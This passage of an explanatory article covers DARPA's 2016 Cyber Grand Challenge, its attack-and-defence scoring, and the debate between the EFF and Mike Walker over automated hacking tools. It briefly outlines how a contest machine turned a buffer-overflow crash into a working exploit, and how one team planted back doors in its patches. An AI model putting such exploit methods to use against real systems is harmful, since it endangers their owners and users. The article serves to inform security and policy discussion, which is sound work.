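# The dual-use debate over Mike Walker's Cyber Grand Challenge

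## What the Cyber Grand Challenge was, and why its machines attacked as well as defended

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest for machines that find, prove and patch flaws in software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, announced it in October 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Mike Walker, a DARPA programme manager, launched and ran the contest. On the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that such machines could also help attackers. Walker accepted that the technology was dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, but thought that developing it in the open would favour defenders.

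DARPA had the machines attack one another as well as defend themselves, and it gave attack and defense equal weight in the final score. How much there was to worry about depends partly on these rules.

### Walker and the year-long gap

Walker joined DARPA in January 2013 after years on red teams, which break into a client's systems to find weak points before a real intruder does. The biography published with his talk *Machine vs. Machine* (2015) lists red-team work on American financial and energy infrastructure. He had also competed at the top international level in capture the flag, a hacking game in which every team runs copies of the same flawed programs and has to protect its own while breaking into the others'. After DARPA he became a senior director at Microsoft Research.

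A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider make a program do what it should not. An exploit is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability to gain control or steal data. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

Walker complained that zero-days last too long. According to figures he gave reporters in July 2016, intruders could use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone else discovered it, and vendors then took a median of 24 days to patch it. Adding a mean to a median gives only a rough total, but it comes to about eleven months, more than nine-tenths of which is the time before discovery. Faster patching alone would therefore do little to shorten it. To close the gap, a machine has to find flaws that defenders don't know about,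 which is also what an attacker most wants a machine to do.

DARPA's favourite example was Heartbleed, a bug that sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in 2014 and left about half a million secure servers open to theft, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Walker wanted to cut the whole cycle to minutes or seconds. The launch announcement (DARPA, 2013) quoted his hope that the term for a new attack might change "from zero-day to zero-second".

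### How a cyber reasoning system works

Under the contest rules (DARPA, 2014), the entrants, known as cyber reasoning systems, could be disqualified for any human help with analysing programs or writing patches. Each system received programs only in compiled form, as processor instructions without the human-readable source code. It then had to analyse each program, prove that a flaw existed, patch the flaw, and keep the program running for its users.

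David Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built the winning system, Mayhem, which combined two methods of analyzing programs, as Brumley explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path. Fuzzing uncovered 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33%, but these figures understate symbolic execution's contribution because it often reached promising code first and then passed it to fuzzing.

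When Mayhem found a flaw, it built an input that demonstrated it. Mayhem could patch a program either by adding general safety checks throughout, which did not require knowing of a flaw, or by rewriting the few instructions that contained a known bug. It then replayed a set of tests to see whether the patched program still worked at close to its original speed, and chose which version to deploy.

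Attackers and defenders do the same analysis and proof work. An attacker needs both to break in, while a defender needs analysis to find what to fix and a proof to check that the fix works. Only the later steps, patching and maintenance, are purely defensive.

### DECREE and the proof of vulnerability

The machines competed on programs written for DECREE, rather than on ordinary software. DECREE was a simplified operating environment that DARPA built on top of Linux and published as open source in June 2014. Its programs had only seven basic operations, for tasks such as claiming memory and sending or receiving data. They could not open their own connections during the final, and they did not use any real-world communication format. DARPA described the programs as "incompatible with any other software in the world".

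The design kept the contest fair, since no team could load its machine with facts about familiar programs. It also kept the contest contained, since an input that broke a DECREE program would do nothing to a bank's server. But the methods also worked on ordinary software. Brumley reports that his group at Carnegie Mellon University ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of them, it produced exploits that would open a command line on the machine, at about $21 each. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK: DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) calls a spiritual successor, used real open-source software instead of an artificial setting.

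Nor did DARPA ask for full exploits. It scored a substitute, the proof of vulnerability. In the 2015 qualifier a suitable crash was enough. The final demanded more, and accepted two kinds of proof:

- Control: the machine makes a rival's program jump to an address agreed with the referee's system and stop there, with a second agreed number in one of the processor's registers.
- A leak: the machine reads a secret value out of a marked region of the rival's memory and hands it to the referee.

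Neither kind of proof requires the attacker's own code to run, so a proof is different from an exploit. The difference is small, though, because steering a program and reading its secrets are much of what an exploit has to achieve. People close to the contest did not distinguish between the two words. Brumley writes of exploits, and Walker's profile at Microsoft Research describes the prototypes as "landing zero-day exploits and writing patches".

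### The scoring rule

In slides for prospective competitors dated November 2013, Walker gave a reason for including attacks in a contest for defenders. Whether a program is secure is an undecidable question, meaning that no general procedure can answer it for every program. A referee therefore cannot inspect a patch and certify it as safe. Walker's alternative, which he called consensus evaluation, tested each patch by letting rivals try to break it and scoring the results.

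DARPA could have used them for measurement and awarded nothing to the attacker. It chose to pay for them. The contest's list of questions and answers set out the rule in 2014, and the last edition before the final, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), confirmed it unchanged. For each program in each round, a machine earned:

score = availability × security × evaluation

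Availability runs from 0 to 1. It falls when a patched program fails its function tests, or when the patch adds more than 20% to the program's file size or more than 5% to its running time or memory use. Security is 2 if no rival proves a vulnerability in the machine's copy during the round, and 1 if any rival does. Evaluation is 1 + x/(N − 1), where x is the number of rivals against which the machine proves a vulnerability and N is the number of machines in the final, so with seven finalists each rival it succeeds against adds 1/6.

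| What happens to one program in one round | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect defence, no successful attack | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Perfect defence, proofs against three of six rivals | 1 × 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| Perfect defence, proofs against all six | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Failed defence, proofs against all six | 1 × 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Failed defence, no successful attack | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Program out of service | 0 × anything | 0 |

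So attack and defence could each double a machine's score. A machine that broke all six rivals but failed to protect its own copy scored the same as one that defended perfectly and attacked nobody. Because the terms were multiplied, successful attacks were worth more to a machine that also defended well. Breaking all six rivals added two points to the score if the machine's own program was safe, but only one if it had been broken.

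The qualifier had favoured defence more than the final did. A replacement program that stopped none of DARPA's own test attacks scored zero for security, and so zero overall, while a machine that proved no vulnerability could still earn 2 for a good patch. Defence was therefore compulsory and attack a bonus, whereas in the final both were bonuses. In a comment on how to break ties in a rehearsal round, someone asked DARPA whether it could drop the attack score first to encourage purely defensive systems. DARPA replied that its tiebreaker already gave defence extra weight in four of its five steps. That preference applied to ties in the rehearsal, and the rule for the final did not change.

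Unlike attacking, patching also took a machine's own program out of service for a full round, during which the machine scored nothing on it. During that round DARPA gave the patch to every rival, following Shannon's maxim that one should assume the enemy knows the system. Rivals could look for holes in the patch or copy it. Suppose rivals were breaking a program every round and its owner had no attack of its own. Unpatched, the program earned 1 point a round. With a good patch, it earned nothing for one round and 2 points a round afterwards, so the owner was level after one patched round and ahead after two. If nobody was attacking, the same patch lost 2 points and gained nothing. Brumley says that when a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, ForAllSecure could do better by running the original with its bug, unless it thought an attack was under way.

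DARPA's publicity described the Cyber Grand Challenge in terms of automatic network defence. Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016) described it as a contest to teach computers "to launch and defend against cyber attacks", which fits the scoring rule better.

### The qualifier and the final

More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *CGC* programme page. Seven had DARPA funding from the outset and the others funded themselves. Twenty-eight teams remained by the qualifier on 3 June 2015, when each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs it had never seen. The programs held 590 known flaws. Walker said the machines together fixed all 590, if you take the best patch from any machine for each flaw, but no single competitor came close. The machines found and proved at least one serious flaw in 73% of the programs. *What is Cyber Grand Challenge*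 (2016), by LegitBS, the organisers of a human capture-the-flag contest, gives a slightly higher count of more than 99 of the 131.

The collective figure is much higher than any single machine's, as one team's result shows. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in 65 programs and rewrote 94. The firm came ninth, two places short of the final. It had found no vulnerability in at least 29 of the programs it rewrote, so a machine could do a fair amount of defending without first working out an attack.

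The seven finalists competed on an isolated network. DARPA's own pages give the length of play as anywhere from "more than eight hours" to "nearly twelve". The start and end times in the event archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, give 9 hours and 12 minutes, over 96 rounds. According to the audited results from DARPA (2016), Mayhem won $2 million for first place, Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million for second, and Mechanical Phish, from Shellphish of Santa Barbara, won $750,000 for third. DARPA spent $55 million on the whole effort according to Reuters, or $58 million according to Walker's Microsoft profile.

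Mayhem won despite crashing more than halfway through the contest, after leading for most of the day, as Zurier (2016) reports in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. The rules probably limited the damage, since a machine's patches and proofs stayed in play without being resubmitted each round.

The machines found fewer flaws than the publicity suggested. Chris Eagle reported in *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a post to a security mailing list, that DARPA fielded 82 programs in the final and that the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of them, mostly through one common type of memory error. In the other 62, every machine received the full defence factor whether or not it had patched anything. The final therefore tested defence against successful attacks in about a quarter of its programs.

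Some of those 20 were still impressive. At least five involved flaws that the programs' authors had introduced unknowingly. DARPA had also planted versions of famous bugs, including the one behind the SQL Slammer worm. The find that struck Walker most was a variant of a bug in the mail program Sendmail. Automatic tools had so much trouble finding the original bug that researchers had published papers on why they missed it, but one machine found and proved the variant, Communications of the ACM reported.

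Walker told the audience after the contest that the prototypes worked only on a very simple research system and that the bugs they had found were less complex than real ones (Pellerin, 2016, *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*). He also predicted that Mayhem would do badly in the human capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacker conference that weekend, saying that any finish but last "would be shocking".

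Mayhem finished last of fifteen teams. The tournament had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format that year, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), so Mayhem was competing in a format it had already played. It scored 72,047 points, about 1,300 fewer than the team just above it. The winners, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley also mentored, scored 113,555. On two of the three days, Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams. Brumley recalls that human players once suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, and that Mayhem produced the exploit in a fraction of a second.

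## The case for caution: the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other critics

Three EFF employees wrote its warning of 4 August 2016, according to Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ*: the lawyer Nate Cardozo, the technologist Jeremy Gillula, and Peter Eckersley, who was the group's chief computer scientist. They called the contest "very cool, very innovative" but said it "could have been a little dangerous".

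Much of the post is friendly to DARPA. The EFF noted that defenders are usually at a disadvantage because they have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. A machine that scanned all exposed software and helped to patch it could offset that disadvantage. The EFF also saw the research as only an incremental step beyond the fuzzing that Google and Microsoft were already doing.

### A worm that finds new flaws as it spreads

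They worried that the same tools could write and launch exploits. An attacker could then build one into a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The best-known early example is the Morris worm, which Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. It spread across the internet through a few known weaknesses, including a flaw in the mail program Sendmail and easily guessed passwords. Morris apparently meant no damage, but the worm kept reinfecting machines it had already reached and drastically slowed thousands of them.

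The Morris worm had a fixed set of ways to break in, so administrators could stop it by closing them. The EFF imagined a successor, which someone might even create by accident, that would discover new zero-days as it spread, so closing one hole would not protect against the next. Nine years later, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) described a similar idea, in which attackers look for vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months beforehand.

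The EFF expected that defensive machines would often fail to patch devices as fast as a worm could attack them, because many devices people already own are hard to update. Some keep their software on a chip that accepts changes only through a physical connection. Others could take an update over the internet, but the manufacturer never built a way to send one. Many more stay in use long after the maker has stopped issuing fixes, a problem the EFF blamed on Android phone makers, mobile carriers and Google. A manufacturer could in theory release a benign worm that broke into its customers' devices to patch them, but this would surprise the owners and might break American anti-hacking law.

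Another option is to block the attack before it reaches the device. People close to the contest had told the EFF that such filters might be one of DARPA's long-term aims. But a filter has to read the traffic, so it works only if the traffic is unencrypted or if every device on the network trusts a firewall to decrypt it. The EFF thought both arrangements created serious security problems. They were also becoming less common on the web, partly because of Eckersley's own work. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* lists Let's Encrypt and HTTPS Everywhere, two projects that spread web encryption, among those he helped to create.

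Eckersley was already worried about old hardware exactly a year before the post, when he discussed AI and computer security with a research analyst. The notes appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015). He believed that engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from scratch to make it secure. His example was the chip that handles a mobile phone's radio connection, which had well-documented bugs that let an attacker take control of the phone remotely. He knew of no credible plan to fix it.

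The EFF feared that a worm would reach unpatchable devices before their owners replaced them with ones that can take updates. If manufacturers stopped selling unpatchable devices, the danger would shrink as owners replaced the old ones, and automated patching might eventually give defenders the advantage the EFF had hoped for.

### Why an obscure thermostat becomes worth attacking

Many badly protected devices are safe for now because attacking them isn't worth the effort. The EFF gave the example of an internet-connected thermostat that few people own. A hacker would probably need days or weeks to find a way in, and would then control only a small number of thermostats, which aren't much use to a hacker.

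In simple terms, an attack pays if

number of devices × value of each device to the attacker > cost of finding a way in

If each thermostat is worth $1 to the attacker and the exploit costs $10,000 in skilled labour, the attacker needs more than 10,000 thermostats to make a profit. If a machine can produce the exploit for $21, the attacker needs only 22.

The $21 is Mayhem's cost per exploit on Debian programs; the other numbers are invented. Finding each new bug cost 28 cents. Brumley compared these costs with the $145,000 that a hacker called Loki made from three working exploits. The comparison is loose because a hacker's earnings aren't the cost of producing an exploit, and results on Debian don't show the price of breaking into a thermostat. Still, the EFF's argument depends only on a large fall in cost, not on any particular figure.

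An attacker could also reuse a tool to go after every household device built on a certain type of processor, rather than one model at a time. The EFF pointed out that Barbie dolls, tea kettles, petrol pumps and traffic lights were connected to the internet in 2016, but not in 1988.

The thermostat's manufacturer could also run the tool, at the same price, and fix the flaws before selling the device. Cheap bug-finding therefore favours attackers only against devices that are already in people's homes and that nobody can update, so the cost argument is only as strong as the argument about patching.

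### What the EFF asked for

The EFF asked whether researchers should stop this work and answered "Absolutely not". It did not want to hold back innovation, and it doubted that anyone could stop the research, since plenty of others could do it. It did not call for outside regulation either, although it thought there might be "some real policy concerns down the road". For the time being, it preferred to leave the matter to the researchers, who were still a small and very experienced group.

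It suggested that they ask questions like these about each tool:

- How hard would it be for someone with the source code to turn a tool for finding and patching flaws into one for exploiting them? Does it need the target's source code, or only the compiled program? Does it stop at inputs that cause a crash, or does it go on to automate the exploit?
- What kinds of system does it target, how widespread are they, and how easily can their owners patch them?
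- What is the worst that could happen if the code leaked to an enemy state or to the makers of ransomware, or if the tool escaped onto the public internet?

The Cyber Grand Challenge machines look dangerous on the first set of questions, since they needed only compiled programs and went beyond crashes to proofs of vulnerability, but much safer on the second, because nobody ran anything important on DECREE. The EFF gave most weight to this last point. It thought the tools posed little danger as they stood, because they would need significant changes to work on real software, and that extra precautions were probably unnecessary. It worried about what might happen "a few years from now" if later rounds of the contest targeted commonplace software.

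That judgement seems fair to the contest's tools, but it is less reassuring about the people who built them, because Mayhem's results on Debian show that at least the winning team knew how to make the changes.

If a tool looked dangerous, the EFF wanted precautions in proportion to the risk. Biologists wear a mask and gloves for some work and use a sealed negative-pressure room for more dangerous work. Security researchers might likewise encrypt their disks when the risk is low and work only on computers with no network connection when it is high.

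Finally, the EFF proposed a virtual "Autonomous Cybersecurity Asilomar Conference". In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to settle how the work could safely resume. They agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk, and the US government issued guidelines along those lines the following year. The EFF hoped that a similar conference would produce guidelines for research on automated hacking and reassure the public that the field wasn't "proceeding blindly forward".

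The precedent fits the proposal imperfectly. The biologists paused their research first. The EFF did not explicitly ask for a pause, though it praised fields in which researchers had reviewed their precautions and "then resumed their work". The biologists' agreement also soon contributed to government rules, and the EFF was not yet calling for that kind of outside intervention.

When Eckersley shared the post, he summed it up by asking whether such research needs a safety protocol. In the comments under Slashdot's *'Mayhem' Wins $2M In DARPA's AI Hacking Contest, Draws EFF Scrutiny*, a reader replied with a blunter objection: "What good does that do against people who follow no rules?" It would not do much if those people can build the tool themselves. The precautions would protect against leaks and accidents at careful laboratories, which might delay the tool's arrival in the wrong hands,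 but the EFF had already conceded that it couldn't prevent others from doing the research.

### How the press reported the warning

Some of the coverage was more alarming than the EFF's post. Fortune's headline, *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2016), turned "could have been a little dangerous" into an unqualified statement. The article attributed to the EFF a fear of "an epidemic of industrial-scale hacks", words that do not appear in the post, and left out the EFF's view that the contest's tools were harmless as built. It also explained the imbalance between attack and defence partly by the difficulty of writing patches automatically, whereas the EFF's main point was that even a good patch is useless if there is no way to install it.

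Nextgov wrote, in its own words, of a "Pandora's box" of self-replicating viruses, but it quoted the EFF as saying it wouldn't ask DARPA to stop innovating. ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?* also said the EFF did not want to halt the project.

### Slow organisations and open code

The EFF was mostly concerned with devices that nobody can patch. *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, also raised concerns about the many systems that could be patched but aren't. It calls the machines a "force multiplier" for offensive teams, which include hired testers as well as criminals, and argues that defenders would gain less because their problems are "seldom technological".

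According to Brookings, a company that finds a flaw in software it has bought usually has to wait for the vendor to fix it. Once the patch arrives, the security team often has to wait again for a weekly or monthly slot in which the business allows changes. Some companies forbid their own staff to scan the network, in case the scan crashes an old server that does something important, "though no one is quite sure what".

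The first of these obstacles is partly about permission. The contest's machines patched compiled programs without any help from a vendor, so a customer with such a machine might be able to do the same if the vendor allowed it. The wait for a maintenance slot is harder to remove through automation. Walker's estimate of how long flaws stay open also left out this wait, because it stopped at the vendor's fix. But most of the gap he described comes before a flaw is discovered, so finding flaws faster would help even a slow organisation. Brookings showed that defenders would get less than the full benefit, but it did not show that attackers would gain more than defenders overall.

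Brookings was not especially alarmed either. It regarded the contest as a technology demonstration and thought that anyone who remembered the network worms of the 1990s and early 2000s might wonder what the fuss was about.

Nine days before the final, Douglas Bonderud had raised a different problem on an IBM blog. Bonderud (2016) understood that DARPA required all competitors to make their code open source, and asked whether malicious actors could use the defensive bots to attack. The question may have understated the risk, because the machines already attacked as part of the game. A criminal who obtained one would need to adapt it to ordinary software but wouldn't have to add the ability to attack. The EFF had treated the source code as something that might leak, whereas Bonderud assumed that anyone could download it. If that was right, disk encryption and isolated computers would offer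 no protection once the code was public. Bonderud still sided with DARPA, because human defenders were already failing to keep up.

### The meeting that didn't happen, and what Eckersley did next

The conference that the EFF proposed seems never to have taken place. The nearest thing was a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 on the malicious use of AI, which Eckersley attended. It covered drones and propaganda as well as hacking, and led to a long report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Eckersley was fifth of the 26 authors, listed in order of contribution. Several of the post's arguments appear in the report, but it doesn't credit individual passages, so we can't tell which were Eckersley's.

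One is the general form of the thermostat argument, that if AI makes attacks cheaper, targets that weren't worth the trouble become worthwhile. Another is the worm scenario, in which Brundage and colleagues imagined that better automated bug-finding first helps large companies and some governments, and that a year or two later criminal groups use it to run ransomware called WannaLaugh. The criminals keep supplying the worm with dozens of new exploits. Fully patched systems mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices don't, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data and equipment. Software makers finally stop it by having healthy machines break into infected ones to remove it, which wrecks millions more devices. The EFF had warned about that sort of aggressive remedy in a footnote to its post.

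The scenario is fictional, and the group knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time. The group also left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

On openness, Brundage and colleagues went further than the EFF had in 2016. They suggested that researchers might assess the risks of some work before deciding how much of it to publish. Computer security researchers already did something similar, often publishing a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit. Brundage and colleagues also suggested that some offensive research might circulate only among trusted organisations. But they were wary of export controls, which had worked badly for encryption, and they doubted that restricting code could succeed by itself, because a determined and well-funded attacker can steal it.

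The critics proposed exercises similar to the Cyber Grand Challenge but with a wider range of attacks, including attempts to trick people, to find out how much skill an attacker needs and how well defences work. They did not treat the original challenge as a mistake.

The EFF helped release the report, and its own statement stressed the related danger that computers are too insecure to be a good platform for important machine-learning systems. Eckersley said in E-Commerce Times' *AI's Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report* that AI "could make cybersecurity either better or worse", and that if precautions take many years to put in place, "you have to start very early". Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, objected in the same article that the recommendations could slow AI development and that few people were trying to use AI for harm. His second point is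 somewhat reassuring about ordinary crime, but less so about a worm, because one person is enough to release it.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss the dangers of AI, with a focus on nuclear and biological weapons. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) describes a meeting of AI security practitioners, standards-setters and policy experts just outside Washington the same month. The second meeting was closer to the subject of the EFF's post, published nearly ten years earlier.

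## The case for openness: Mike Walker, DARPA and their defenders

Walker had talked to reporters about misuse before the EFF published its warning. At a briefing in July 2016, he played down suggestions that people could use the contest's technology maliciously in the real world, according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*. His reasons were that it was unclear whether techniques developed for the contest would work on real software, and that DARPA was committed to getting the technology into wide use. Once it was "democratized", he thought, misuse would not be feasible because somebody would already have fixed the bugs the tools found.

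He came back to the subject at the final in August. Simonite reported in *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* that Walker accepted that some of the capabilities on display could eventually help people attack networks. "All computer security tools are dual use," Walker said. "The difference between offensive and defensive use is often openness." DARPA had held the contest in the open and was publishing all its data, which he claimed would tilt the technology towards protection.

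Walker seems never to have answered the EFF directly. His July remarks came before its post, and his August remarks, made at about the time it appeared, don't mention it. In July he thought misuse would not be feasible, but in August he made only the weaker claim that the balance favoured defence, which is much easier to support.

### Why wide use might protect people

Walker's July argument assumes that similar tools find similar bugs. If a software company runs a bug-finding machine on its own program before release, as the thermostat's manufacturer could, an attacker with the same machine will find little that is new. The attacker is left with roughly

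bugs the attacker's tool finds − bugs that someone has already patched

If only the attacker has such a tool, hardly anyone has patched those bugs and the attacker can use nearly all of them. If everyone has it, the company can go first, because it has the program before anyone else does. Say the tool finds 100 bugs and the company patches 95 of them. A criminal with the same tool has five left. A criminal with a better, private tool that finds those 100 and 50 more has 55. (All these numbers are invented.)

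Defenders need tools about as good as the attackers', they need to run them first, and the patches have to reach the devices. The EFF worried about that last condition because some devices can't be updated by anyone. Walker did not address this objection in his remarks.

Simonite noted that security companies, researchers and criminals already used automatic tools to look for vulnerabilities, but according to Walker, humans still did all the work of writing and deploying patches. A contest that automated patching therefore added something defenders lacked. It also funded better automatic attacks, so this doesn't settle which side gained more.

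Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research, said after watching the final that automatic fixes would be a very big deal for products like Windows and Office. Tim Bryant of Raytheon, whose machine Rubeus was one of the seven finalists, expected to use the technology with the company's security customers and to talk to operators of critical infrastructure. The organisers had modelled six of the contest's flaws on ones that had caused havoc online, including Heartbleed and the flaw behind the Morris worm. Together, the machines fixed five of the six.

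Walker's other reason, that the techniques might not work on real software, could only be temporary. In remarks reported by the Department of War (then the Department of Defense), he compared the machines to Stanley, the self-driving car that won DARPA's Grand Challenge in 2005. Stanley could not drive on streets or handle traffic, but by 2016 self-driving cars descended from it were on American roads. If the comparison held, machines that could deal with ordinary software were perhaps a decade away. Walker wanted such machines, and he asked the audience to imagine getting a text message from one that had just learned of a flaw in their document reader and written the patch itself.

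The EFF also thought the prototypes harmless as they stood. For their successors, Walker had to rely on openness.

### Defence as the stated aim

DARPA presented the contest as defensive from the beginning. In its October 2013 announcement, it called the contest a "cyber defense tournament" and asked readers to imagine a computer with a "check engine" light for new security problems. In his 2015 talk, Walker said he hoped the technology might someday overturn an "attacker-dominated status quo". On the day of the final, he said the contest had proved that "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense" was possible, according to a Nextgov article that also reported the EFF's warning.

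DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) uses similar wording. Machines competed in five "areas of excellence": analysis, patching, vulnerability scanning, keeping services running, and network defence. "Vulnerability scanning" was the ability to build an input that proved a flaw in a program on a rival's computer. In the final, machines would "challenge" one another with these inputs. The list is a reasonable account of what DARPA hoped to get out of the contest, but someone who read only the list might not realise that the machines would attack each other.

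Walker also told the Las Vegas audience that the military uses would be the same as the civilian ones, because the military buys its software from the same big vendors as everyone else. The Department of War quoted him as saying that if an "open-technology revolution" made that software easier to defend, "we benefit along with everyone else". The 2014 rules had started from the same problem, that the department, its contractors and industry all depended on the same commercial products and the same slow cycle of intrusion and repair.

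But Walker's answer covers only protection. Other countries' governments use many of the same products, so a machine that finds flaws in them would also be useful to military hackers, and he didn't rule out that use. The department's article about the event also included an illustration of an Army research programme, with a caption describing an interest in "cyber and electronic warfare capabilities like those on display" at the contest as a way to improve commanders' awareness of what was going on. A caption is weak evidence, and awareness isn't the same as breaking into systems, but someone in the Army seems to have seen uses for the machines beyond patching.

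### Were the proofs of vulnerability exploits?

At a press briefing before the final, Walker said, "We don't require systems to write exploits." He added that the machines did have to prove that software was vulnerable by gaining very specific control of it and showing this to a referee. Yet the Microsoft Research profile credits the prototypes with zero-day exploits, while also calling them "cyberdefense AI".

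Walker's remark was accurate about the rules. A machine could score by steering a rival's program to an agreed address or by reading out a secret value. DARPA confirmed to competitors in 2014 that a machine did not have to run its own code on the rival's computer, which is what an intruder usually wants to do.

Other builders besides Brumley called the proofs exploits anyway. In *Mechanical Phish*, an account of the Shellphish team's machine, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) write that the final required "actual exploits (not just crashes)", and that after the qualifier the teams had to add a component to write them.

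Their worked example shows how little separates the two. A program sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a user's name, and the fuzzer happens to send a longer one. The extra bytes overwrite the return address, which determines where the program goes next, and the program crashes. A crash was enough to score in the qualifier. For the final, Mechanical Phish followed the crashing input through the program by symbolic execution and found that the four bytes after the first 20 controlled the return address. It could then solve for an input that would make the program run the attacker's code, with that code in the first 20 bytes and its location in the next four.

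Shellphish had therefore built a machine that could do more than the rules required. A proof that only sent the program to the referee's address would have used the same analysis, with a different number in the last four bytes.

*Mechanical Phish* broke 15 of the final's 82 programs, and the next best machine broke 11. But it relied on a list of known crash types and known ways to exploit each, and it could not arrange a program's memory in advance the way human attackers often do.

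If an exploit is any input that uses a flaw to take control or steal data, both kinds of proof count as exploits. Walker's distinction makes sense only if "exploit" means a finished weapon, with code that does some further harm.

### What DARPA published and what the teams kept

MIT Technology Review reported in July 2016 that teams had to release all their code as open source, and Bonderud believed the same when he worried that criminals might download the machines. The claim appears to be wrong, at least as a general rule.

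Under the 2014 rules, DARPA claimed no rights to software from self-funded teams and did not require them to publish it. DARPA also did not intend to show the teams' technical papers to anyone outside the government, except contractors who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Teams with DARPA funding had separate terms, set out in a funding announcement, and DARPA could change the rules at any time, so some teams may have been required to publish their software.

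The teams' actions make it unlikely that they were all obliged to release their code. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the Santa Barbara team wrote that it had "decided" to make its system completely open source and that no other team had yet done so. ForAllSecure, which had DARPA funding, turned Mayhem into a commercial product. Alex Rebert, who led the team, recalled on the company's own podcast that the contest paid for two years of research on "an important product" (Vamosi, *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*).

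The confusion may have come from another promise DARPA officials made before the final, that all the software the machines wrote would go on a public server permanently. That covers the patches and proofs they produced, but not the machines' own code.

| Material | Who could get it |
|---|---|
| DECREE, sample programs and documentation | Anyone |
| The machines' patches, proofs of vulnerability and network traffic from the final | Anyone |
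| Software for running and displaying the contest | Anyone, after the event |
| Teams' technical papers | The government and its contractors, under the 2014 rules |
| *Mechanical Phish* | Anyone, from August 2016 |
| The other six finalists' machines | Their own teams, as of early 2017 |

DARPA was generous in what it released. After the qualifier, it planned to publish the test programs with their source code, the machines' proofs and patches, and a detailed list of the finalists' scores. Lunge Technology's public archive adds the infrastructure of both events, the source code of the tools, and software for replaying the final round by round. DARPA was more guarded before the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues complain that it withheld a working copy of the contest system, to stop teams from preparing attacks on it, and kept the full formula for performance penalties secret.

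An outsider could therefore study the attacks and patches from the final but could not run most of the machines that had made them. That is very open by the standards of research, but well short of the "democratized" technology in Walker's July argument, because a small software company could not download Mayhem and check its own product before a criminal did. Bonderud's fear was also mostly misplaced, because criminals could not download Mayhem either.

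*Mechanical Phish* was the exception. Its makers said it had landed more successful exploits than any other machine in the final, and the parts published on Shellphish's *Mechanical Phish* page include a patcher and tools for producing proofs of vulnerability. Anyone concerned about leaks had most reason to worry about this machine, and its makers had released it freely. But it was built for DECREE, and Help Net Security's *Open sourced* described the first release as incomplete and jumbled, requiring "patience and determination" from users. The most reusable part was angr, the team's general toolkit for analysing programs, which the contest had made much faster and more reliable. Other laboratories and companies later used the improved version in their own research.

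DARPA later asked for more openness in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). *AIxCC Rules v5* (2024) lists open-source requirements among the rule revisions, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* was set up for the systems of all seven finalists.

### Openness inside the game

The contest also tested openness on a small scale, because DARPA gave each machine's patches to its rivals. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) calls the whole competition "as transparent as possible" within the limits of fairness and security. Rebert thought sharing patches worked. He told Vamosi that if teams had patched in private, it would have been very hard to know whether a patch was secure or just obscure. Because rivals could analyse every patch, he said, "we have to do a good job".

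Shellphish's machine put code into its patches meant to confuse or freeze the tools rivals would use to study them, and one of these tricks froze the organisers' own display system. The machine also added a back door to its patches so that Shellphish could break into any copies other teams used.

This was within the spirit of a hacking game, and nobody would expect an honest vendor to do it, but it undermines the simple version of Walker's argument. The patches were public, and a team that trusted one would have been worse off. Publishing compiled code helps defenders only if they can work out what it does, and Shellphish had worked to prevent that. Readable source code would have been much harder to booby-trap.

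### The winners and a columnist

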